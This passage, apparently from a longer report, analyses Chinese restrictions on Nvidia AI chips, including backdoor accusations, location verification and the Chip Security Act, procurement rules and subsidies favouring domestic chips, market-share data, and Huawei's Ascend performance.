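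Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it, but the best-known one let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This suggests that people who possess a piece of hardware can often get round its controls, which is a different point from Nvidia's and a problem for anyone hoping to track smuggled chips.

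Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to build a kill switch, because its sales everywhere would suffer if one were discovered. But its denial doesn't prove that no kill switch exists, since a company under a secret government order would also deny it. Nvidia has less commercial reason to avoid location checks, which don't necessarily give anyone the power to stop a chip.

### How a chip could reveal where it is

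An AI accelerator has no satellite receiver, and it reaches the internet only through the server that houses it. The server's internet address gives a rough location, but a smuggler can easily disguise that. More reliable methods measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
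3. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it, signs the number with the secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The trusted computer measures the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away.

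Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a computer in nearby Singapore checks their location by timing their replies. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer. If a chip answers in 2 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. If it takes 30, it could be in China or on a slow network, and an inspector would have to look. A smuggler could not defeat the check by leaving a computer in Malaysia to forward the messages to China, because they would still take time to travel there and back. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to answer from Malaysia, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key.

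The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether a chip in Shenzhen is in a company's data centre or a military one across town.

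Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers install on their servers. It combines communication delays with data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it as an option in 2025 and announced on 30 November 2026 that it would become a requirement for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. The companies would use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. At the time of the announcement, it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

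Customers know about Fleet Intelligence and install it, so it is not a backdoor. But its history gives Chinese buyers reason to worry, because within about a year Nvidia had made the optional tool a condition of supply for some customers, under pressure from Washington over smuggling.

### What remote shutdown would require

Disabling a chip remotely requires a function inside it that stops it working and a way to trigger that function. The trigger could be a signed command sent over the internet, which a data centre can block by cutting off outside traffic to the servers that hold its accelerators. Alternatively, the chip could be designed to stop unless it receives a signed renewal every few months, in which case cutting it off from the internet would cause it to shut down.

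Software updates are a third way Nvidia could add a tracking or shutdown function, even to a chip that had none when delivered. The operator would still have to install the update, but refusing updates means going without security fixes. Nvidia's data-centre chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which keeps out malicious firmware but also prevents a Chinese owner from replacing Nvidia's firmware with its own.

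A buyer can test for some of these functions. Engineers can run a server on an isolated network and record every message it tries to send, which should expose a chip that regularly reports its position. They can also leave the server offline for months to see whether it stops working, or extract the firmware and search for undocumented commands. A dormant function that responds only to a secret number is much harder to find. A 128-bit number has more possible values than all the world's computers could try. Examining the circuits is also little help, because a chip of the H20's generation has about 80 billion transistors. Taking the chip apart layer by layer destroys it and reveals nothing about the next one.

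Because tests can prove that a backdoor exists but not that a chip has none, Nvidia could never fully satisfy the CAC's demand for proof. If the CAC had found a backdoor, it could easily have proved it by publishing the firmware version and the trigger, which engineers anywhere with an H20 could check. It has published neither in the sixteen months since the summons. Intelligence agencies do sometimes keep such discoveries secret, but a government that wanted to put companies off the H20 had good reason to publish any backdoor it found.

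### The Chip Security Act

The CAC cited real American proposals. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which as first drafted would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

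The bill has since become less intrusive. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 still required location verification before export but allowed a year to introduce it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip "has been illegally diverted". The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose, so it could meet the requirement by sending inspectors and leave the chips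 unchanged. Rehman objects that predictably scheduled audits would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by its supporters, states that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The clause does not prevent Nvidia from building a kill switch or another law from requiring one, which a suspicious reader in Beijing would notice.

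American companies publicly disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that he recalled Nvidia's staff privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Even if Foster's account is right, it shows only that Nvidia could add tracking.

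By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The sponsors needed no further approvals after his, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. At a hearing the same day Huang, who had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

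| Function | Does it exist? | Would the Chip Security Act require it? | Public evidence that the H20 secretly contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes, as software that customers install | Possibly, but the Commerce Department could choose inspections | None |
| Remote shutdown | Technically possible; Nvidia denies building it | No | None; a state-linked account asserted it without a test |
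| Concealed remote access | Technically possible; Nvidia denies building it | No | None |

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch diversions to China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, but they were not part of Nvidia's chips. Even so, the report is unlikely to have made American assurances more convincing to Chinese officials.

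### A real concern or a pretext?

China has good historical reasons to distrust American hardware. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing surveillance tools. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to foreign governments. Nvidia is also subject to American law, so its good intentions would not protect Chinese customers if the US government ordered it to act against them.

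The security argument also suited industrial policy. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. It recommended domestic chips and operating systems for sensitive posts, the same advice officials would have given if they wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

Beijing's later approvals of the H200 count against the accusation that Nvidia hid a backdoor in the H20. The two chips are from the same generation, so anyone who believed the accusation would have little reason to trust the H200. Beijing also has not published any order for commercial data centres to remove the H20s they already had.

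The approvals are easier to reconcile with a general wariness of American chips. The August 2025 guidance was strictest about government work, where spying would reveal more than it would at a video app. Limiting the number of chips also makes sense if officials fear a shutdown, because losing 10,000 chips would do much less harm than losing a million. Restricting Nvidia's chips to training has some security logic too, because inference handles users' data. But each of these measures also helps Chinese chipmakers, so they are weak evidence of which motive mattered more. Officials also asked companies why they could not buy Chinese chips instead, which looks more like industrial policy.

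The fairest reading is that the concern about an American supplier is real, and that the claim about the H20 is unproven but officials found it useful. Security can affect what Beijing will accept even if it is not the main motive.

### Micron and Huawei

China treated the American memory maker Micron much more severely than Nvidia. The CAC opened a formal cybersecurity review of the company on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron's products had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them, and some removed Micron chips from their supply chains, according to Geopolitechs. The CAC cited serious security problems but gave no technical details. In 2024 an industry association with official backing called for a similar review of Intel, but the government took no substantial action.

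China may have treated the three companies differently because Micron's products were easier to replace. Chinese companies could buy memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic suppliers, so a ban on Micron did them little harm. Intel's processors and Nvidia's accelerators were harder to replace. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if security alone had driven these decisions, China would probably have reviewed Nvidia, whose chips run the country's most advanced AI models, before Micron, which makes memory.

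The United States has used similar reasoning against Huawei. Congress barred federal agencies from buying the company's equipment in 2018, and in 2022 the communications regulator stopped approving new Huawei products for sale. American officials argued that Huawei's equipment would be a danger even if nobody had found a backdoor in it, because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. They have also said that Huawei can secretly access mobile networks, which Huawei denies, but they have not published technical proof.

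Britain instead had a dedicated centre examine Huawei's source code for years. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. Even with the centre's access to source code, the board could offer only limited assurance that the equipment was safe. Nvidia is unlikely to give the CAC similar access to its own code.

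The comparison with Huawei weakens American complaints about the H20 affair. Washington restricted Huawei because of what Beijing might order the company to do, so it can't easily dismiss the same argument about what Washington might order Nvidia to do. The main difference is that American officials put their restrictions into published law, whereas Beijing made an accusation without publishing a finding and restricted the chips through private guidance.

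### Traceable chips in an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power each uses to train AI, each would need a way to count and locate the other's chips. Chips that respond to location checks could help with this without inspectors in every data centre, but the CAC has said that China cannot trust such chips.

Disclosure would remove part of the objection, because a function that both governments know about and have tested is not a backdoor. But whoever ran the timing computers would still learn where China's computing power is located, which would be useful for sanctions or sabotage as well as for verification. And as long as only Nvidia could sign the firmware, China would have to trust that no later update added other functions to the location check. Giving Chinese officials control of the keys and computers would solve that problem, but Washington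 would then have to trust the results.

The Chip Security Act may make such a scheme harder to negotiate. The Act is meant to catch chips on their way to China, so Chinese officials will first encounter location verification as a way to enforce American export controls. A scheme limited to American chips also wouldn't cover Huawei's. Nvidia's location checks could therefore reveal a smaller share of China's computing power as Beijing replaces Nvidia's chips.

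## How do procurement rules and subsidies steer buyers to Chinese chips?

Chinese authorities create demand for domestic AI chips through approved-product lists, conditions on state funding, local quotas and cheaper electricity. These measures apply regardless of what Washington allows Nvidia to sell, unlike the blocks on particular Nvidia products. They restrict government bodies and state-owned companies the most. Private internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which buy far more AI chips, have more freedom.

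Huawei, with its Ascend line, is the largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba and Baidu each have their own chip designer, T-Head and Kunlunxin. The best-known independent designers are Cambricon, nicknamed "China's Nvidia", and Hygon, which also sells central processors.

### Approved chips for government buyers

Beijing has spent years replacing foreign hardware and software in sensitive state computer systems, in a campaign known as Xinchuang. It began with products such as central processors, operating systems and databases. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry (MIIT) had added AI chips to an official procurement list for the first time. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*, the ministry did so before Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December, so the listing was not a response to his announcement.

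The evidence for this list comes from press reports, and the ministry did not comment, according to 3DTested's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*. Reports also differ on which suppliers are listed. TrendForce describes Huawei and Cambricon as two of the suppliers, while Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that they were the only ones.

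A separate security certification is better documented because the agencies published the results. On 26 May 2026, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and the state's testing centre for secrecy technology announced the first AI chips to pass their "secure and reliable" tests. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026) reports that the nine chips came from Huawei, T-Head, Hygon, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certificates last three years. All nine passed at Level I, and the agencies have not announced a higher certification for any AI chip, according to *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

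It is less clear how far the certificate obliges anyone to buy certified products. DIGITIMES describes the system as a reference standard for government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure, while Tom's Hardware calls it a de facto procurement catalogue. Since December 2023, official procurement standards have explicitly obliged government bodies to require certified processors and operating systems in the desktop computers they buy. No equivalent rule for AI chips appears to be public.

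Cambricon, Kunlunxin and another designer, Enflame, are missing from the May list. That may not mean their chips failed. Companies choose whether to submit products, an unnamed source told the South China Morning Post, according to Tom's Hardware. But Cambricon was on the ministry's December list, so a state buyer who consulted both lists would find it on only one.

Government buyers must also favour domestic goods on price. Under a State Council notice that took effect on 1 January 2026, they deduct 20 per cent from the price of goods made in China when comparing bids with foreign ones. They treat a Chinese supplier's bid of 100 million yuan as 80 million, so a foreign supplier must bid less than 80 million to win on price. This preference may disadvantage Nvidia less than it appears to, because agencies usually buy whole servers, and a server that a Chinese company assembles in China may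 count as domestic even if it contains American chips.

State buyers can follow all these rules and still not use the chips they buy. 3DTested notes that much public-sector software depends on Nvidia's CUDA platform and is hard to move to Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. An executive at a state-owned financial institution told the Financial Times that most of the Chinese AI chips the institution had bought were idle for this reason. Procurement figures therefore overstate how much Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's in actual use.

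### The ban in state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported a measure that also reaches private companies. Two unnamed sources said the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators had told projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. They would decide case by case for projects further along.

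The sources did not identify the regulators, and they did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. According to one source, the guidance had already stopped a data centre project in a northwestern province before construction began. A private technology company was developing the data centre with state money and had planned to use Nvidia chips.

The ban could cover much of the industry. Reuters' review of government tenders found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some. As the sources described it, the rule has no minimum amount, so accepting even a small grant bars a developer from installing foreign chips anywhere in the project. A company that badly wants Nvidia's chips therefore has a reason to refuse the money. ByteDance can afford to, but a small operator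 in a poor province may not be able to.

The treatment of half-built projects avoids some waste, because a developer that has already designed the power supply, cooling and software around Nvidia's chips would pay heavily to redesign them. It also leaves room for evasion, because a developer near the 30 per cent threshold would have an incentive to overstate its progress, and Reuters does not explain how officials measure it.

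### Local quotas and a national network

Some city governments set targets for Chinese chips before the central government's campaign against the H20. In March 2024 Shanghai published a plan under which Chinese chips would make up more than half of the computing chips in the city's new AI data centres by 2025. The next month the city of Beijing published its own plan, which aimed for AI computing infrastructure with entirely Chinese hardware and software by 2027. It also offered companies that bought Chinese AI chips a subsidy in proportion to their investment.

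These city plans are public, but the evidence for a national quota is weaker. In August 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that publicly owned computing centres across the country had to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Under such a quota, the operator decides which work runs on which chips. If officials count chips rather than computing power, an operator can meet the quota with cheap Chinese inference cards and keep its most demanding work on Nvidia chips. Mixed data centres are also awkward to run, because Nvidia and Ascend chips need different software and cannot easily share one training job.

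The central government may go further. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC, the state planning agency, was drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on a national network of AI data centres. At least 80 per cent of the technology, including the accelerators, would be Chinese. State telecommunications companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and the network would be in place by 2028, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*.

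The plan would create a very large guaranteed market. If half the money went on chips and 80 per cent of that on Chinese ones, Chinese chipmakers would receive about $118 billion over five years. That is nearly $24 billion a year, twice what Huawei expects to earn from AI processors in 2026. James (2026) points out in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that Chinese factories might not be able to make that many chips in time. The June reports also describe a draft, so the 80 per cent figure is what planners wanted and does not yet bind anyone.

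### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

Chinese chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and some local governments subsidise the extra cost. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have plentiful power, had increased subsidies that could halve the electricity bills of large data centres. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. The newspaper said the subsidies followed complaints to regulators from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent about the cost of running domestic chips, which needed 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also describes energy subsidies for data centres that use less efficient Chinese chips.

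To see what such a discount is worth, consider an operator choosing between H20s and Chinese chips for the same amount of inference. The prices and quantities here are illustrative. A data centre with 10,000 H20s, each using 1 kilowatt with its share of servers and cooling, consumes 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. Chinese chips that are 40 per cent less economical need about 122.6 million. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the annual bills are:

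| Choice | Electricity used (million kWh) | Price (yuan per kWh) | Annual bill (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 87.6 | 0.60 | 52.6 |
| Chinese chips, no discount | 122.6 | 0.60 | 73.6 |
| Chinese chips, half price | 122.6 | 0.30 | 36.8 |

The Chinese chips cost 21 million yuan a year more to run than the H20 without the subsidy, but nearly 16 million less with it. They would break even at a discount of about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4), so a half-price tariff more than covers their extra consumption. The same tariff would make any chip cheaper to run than the H20 if it used less than twice as much electricity.

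Electricity is a small part of the total cost, though. At 90,000 yuan each, the 10,000 H20s would cost 900 million yuan. Over five years, the subsidised operator saves about 79 million yuan on electricity compared with running H20s, or 9 per cent of the H20s' purchase price. If the Chinese chips needed for the same work cost 10 per cent more than the H20s, the operator would still lose money by choosing them, even before paying engineers to adapt its software. The subsidy deals with the companies' complaint about electricity bills, but it can't make up for chips that are much worse value.

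The subsidy also affects where companies build. A remote province with cheap power suits training, which can run anywhere, and inference that can tolerate a delay. Services that need very fast responses work better near users in the coastal cities, where these discounts do not apply.

### Pressure to run models on Chinese chips

The central government is also trying to make Chinese chips easier to use. On 22 May 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the NDRC, said the commission was guiding efforts to step up the adaptation of Chinese AI models to Chinese chips, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The public statement set no deadline or penalty.

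If DeepSeek releases a model that already runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips, hospitals and banks can use it without rewriting the software that connects the model to the hardware. MERICS notes that DeepSeek and other developers have announced versions of their models for Chinese chips. Such models could help Huawei more than a single large order would, because they weaken the main reason users stay with Nvidia.

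Officials have gone beyond encouraging companies to use Chinese chips for inference. When they offered companies a quota of H200s for training in July 2026, they wanted inference to run on Chinese chips. They also limited the H200s to publicly available data and barred their use on sensitive information such as customer records, according to 권 (2026), in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*, which relays a report in The Information. These data limits would also affect some training. An online shop could use its H200s to train a general model on public web pages, but would need Chinese chips to refine it on its customers' orders.

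### Chip plants, state funds and the Five-Year Plan

Beijing also presses chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. On 30 December 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that companies seeking permission to build or expand chip plants had to show that at least half of their equipment was Chinese. The government had not published the rule. Officials usually rejected applications that fell short, but relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines where Chinese tools were not fully available. AI chips are made on those advanced lines, so a strict rule would have forced their makers to use less proven machines just as Beijing was telling data centres to buy more Chinese chips.

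The state also invests directly. The national semiconductor fund helped set up a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry in January 2025. That December, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a further 200 to 500 billion yuan of support for the chip industry. By the end of May 2026, the semiconductor fund was reportedly leading DeepSeek's first funding round, at a valuation of $45 billion before the new money, according to *网信产业动态周报*. Unlike a chip factory, DeepSeek buys chips, so the fund could use its position as a shareholder to press it to choose Ascend, although no public report shows that it has made this a condition.

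The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) provides the political authority for many of these measures. The Communist Party published its recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026. The recommendations call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies, with integrated circuits first on the list. They also call for the government to buy more products of Chinese innovation.

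The recommendations are the best documented of these policies but also the least specific. They set no market share for Chinese chips and do not mention Nvidia. They take effect through the officials who carry them out. A provincial governor who subsidises an Ascend data centre can cite the plan as justification, while one who subsidises an Nvidia data centre has to explain the choice. This may be how measures such as the electricity discounts spread without a single national order.

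### Market shares and sales

The most consistent series of market shares comes from IDC, a market research company that counts the accelerator cards each supplier ships to China. Its figures for 2025 appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. Its figures for the first half of 2026 appear in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Some shares in the table are calculated from IDC's shipment numbers.

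| Supplier | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 70% | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | about 24% | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | – | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 1% | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 3% | – | 4% |
| Hygon | – | – | 3% |
| AMD | – | 4% | – |
| All Chinese suppliers | about 30% | 41% | at least 47% |
| **Total cards shipped** | **about 2.7 million** | **about 4.0 million** | **about 2.0 million** |

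The last Chinese total counts only the five companies that 凤凰网 names. IDC tracks eleven Chinese chipmakers, and the other six share the remaining 19 per cent with AMD and any other foreign suppliers. The true Chinese share is therefore between 47 and 66 per cent. The headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, is consistent with that range.

Nvidia's shipments rose in 2025 from about 1.9 million cards to 2.2 million, but its share fell because Chinese suppliers' shipments grew faster, from about 820,000 cards to 1.65 million. Huawei's share also fell that year because smaller Chinese companies more than quadrupled their combined shipments. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000.

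These figures cannot show how much of the change Beijing's demand measures caused. 凤凰网 attributes Nvidia's decline to US export controls, which limited its supply, and to growing Chinese competition. Beijing also blocked the H200 throughout the first half of 2026. The total market was about 1.9 million cards in the first half of 2025 and about 2 million a year later, so Chinese suppliers seem to have gained mainly by replacing Nvidia's cards. Subsidies and procurement lists may decide which Chinese chip a buyer chooses, but many of these buyers could not get the Nvidia chip they wanted anyway.

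IDC's count also conflicts with Nvidia's account. According to Free Malaysia Today, Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero from 95 per cent in 2022. Huang gave the Associated Press the same 95 per cent figure (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Nvidia was probably referring to legal sales of its advanced data-centre chips, while IDC seems to count a wider range of cards. Few of the 678,000 cards from early 2026 can have been H200s, since US officials called H200 shipments "trivial" that July. The rest may include less powerful server cards or chips that reached China through unofficial channels. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300.

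Counting cards also hides large differences in computing power, because a small inference card counts as much as an H200. Using a narrower definition, DIGITIMES (2026) estimates that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.12 million "high-end" cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure for all Chinese cards. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to make more than half of the Chinese suppliers' sales.

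Huawei is not a listed company and publishes little about its chip business. It projects $12 billion in AI processor revenue for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AI Brief (2026), a newsletter, puts the previous year's figure at $7.5 billion, which would mean a 60 per cent increase.

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, so its sales are easier to check. Its quarterly report, 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), shows revenue of 3.53 billion yuan (about $530 million) for July to September 2026, double that of a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months was 9.53 billion yuan, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2024. The report lists 123 million yuan of one-off government grants over those nine months, only 3 per cent of net profit. Cambricon benefits from Beijing's policy mostly because its customers have fewer foreign chips to choose from.

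*寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026) reports that the company has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028. After the first nine months of that period, it would need to average about 10 billion yuan a quarter to reach the target, nearly three times its latest quarterly revenue. It is also behind on volume. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, but the 5 per cent market share IDC gives the company implies only about 100,000 in the first half.

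Cambricon's inventories reached 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, more than its revenue for the year so far. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Cambricon is securing supplies for future deliveries. It also reports that contract liabilities, mostly advance payments from customers, fell from 188 million yuan to 141 million over the quarter. Cambricon is therefore paying for most of this stock itself, expecting buyers to still want its chips when they are ready.

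## How much of China's need can domestic chips meet?

Chinese AI chips can run trained models for many users but are weakest at training the largest ones. In late 2026, Chinese companies cannot get enough domestic chips to replace Nvidia's. Huawei's newest accelerator does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H200. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators Huawei can make, and about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei is likely to produce in 2026 depends on foreign memory.

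### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the 910C. Its current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage of inference in which a chip processes the user's whole request at once. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the later stage of inference in which a chip generates the answer and needs fast memory. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026 and has promised the 950DT for the last quarter of that year.

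| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 780 (at 16 bits) | 128 GB HBM | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB, probably not standard HBM | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB HBM | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 to 5,000 | 288 GB HBM | 8,000 |
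| Nvidia Rubin | about 17,500 | 288 GB HBM | 22,000 |

Most of the Ascend figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's supply of computing power. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* gives the same memory figures for the 950DT, taken from Huawei's announcement. The 950DT has five-sixths of the H200's memory bandwidth but only half its arithmetic speed, so it comes closer to the H200 in decode than in training.

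Huawei's 950 is weaker than its 910C by total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) took this as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cut each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Huawei probably did this so that more of the dies would work, which is compatible with the factories struggling.

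Nvidia's lead over Huawei has grown again after years of shrinking. Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018, and Nvidia's B200 was about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 at 4 bits, though less than five times as fast at 8 bits. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is about 17.5 times as fast as the 950 at 4 bits.

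Rated speeds also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C's rated speed is about 80 per cent of the H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed only 60 per cent as well as the H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has faster memory.

Huawei's domestic rivals may have faster chips. According to a broker's note quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, Cambricon's 690 performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 70 per cent of the H200's speed, and has 196 gigabytes of HBM. The broker said the chip had been in mass production since early 2026, but Cambricon had not formally launched it by September.

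### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slow chips by connecting more of them. According to IEEE ComSoc, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip cannot match Nvidia's, but he called Huawei's large systems the most powerful in the world.

Nvidia's standard system puts 72 chips in one rack. Copper cables let every chip send 900 gigabytes a second to any other, even when all 72 are transmitting. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Each chip gets 400 gigabytes a second across the whole system. Huawei's larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips.

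Huawei cannot give every pair of chips in the SuperPoD a full-speed connection. The system has eight pods, each with 16 racks of 64 chips, or 1,024 chips per pod. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows real work.

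The design suits some models better than others. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain hundreds of small sub-networks and use only a few for each word. Engineers can spread those experts over many chips, so each chip holds less of the model and the chips exchange only small messages. Work that moves large blocks of data between distant chips gains much less.

Huawei's systems use much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of computing. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for a 72-chip system from Nvidia's first Blackwell generation. The Huawei system does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic with 3.9 times the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. The ratio is closer to 1.5 when the comparison is with Nvidia's older H200, which uses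 about 1.25 kilowatts per chip including its server.

China can afford the electricity more easily than most countries. Running a CloudMatrix all year costs about 2.9 million yuan in electricity at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while its 384 chips cost about 42 million yuan at September 2026 prices.

Making up for weaker chips by using more of them also makes a system fail more often. If a chip, together with its cables and optical parts, fails on average once in 50,000 hours (nearly six years), a system of 72 Nvidia B300s will have a failure about every 29 days. Huawei needs 486 Ascend 950s to match that system's 4-bit arithmetic, and those will have a failure about every four days. A full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips will have one about every six hours. These rates are illustrative, but more parts mean more failures whatever the true rate is. In training, one failure can stop the whole job and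 force engineers to restart it from the last saved copy.

### Wafers and yield at SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors on silicon wafers, each of which holds many dies. US sanctions have barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020, but TSMC still made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei obtained them through a front company. A teardown found TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the chip's success is weak evidence of what SMIC can do alone.

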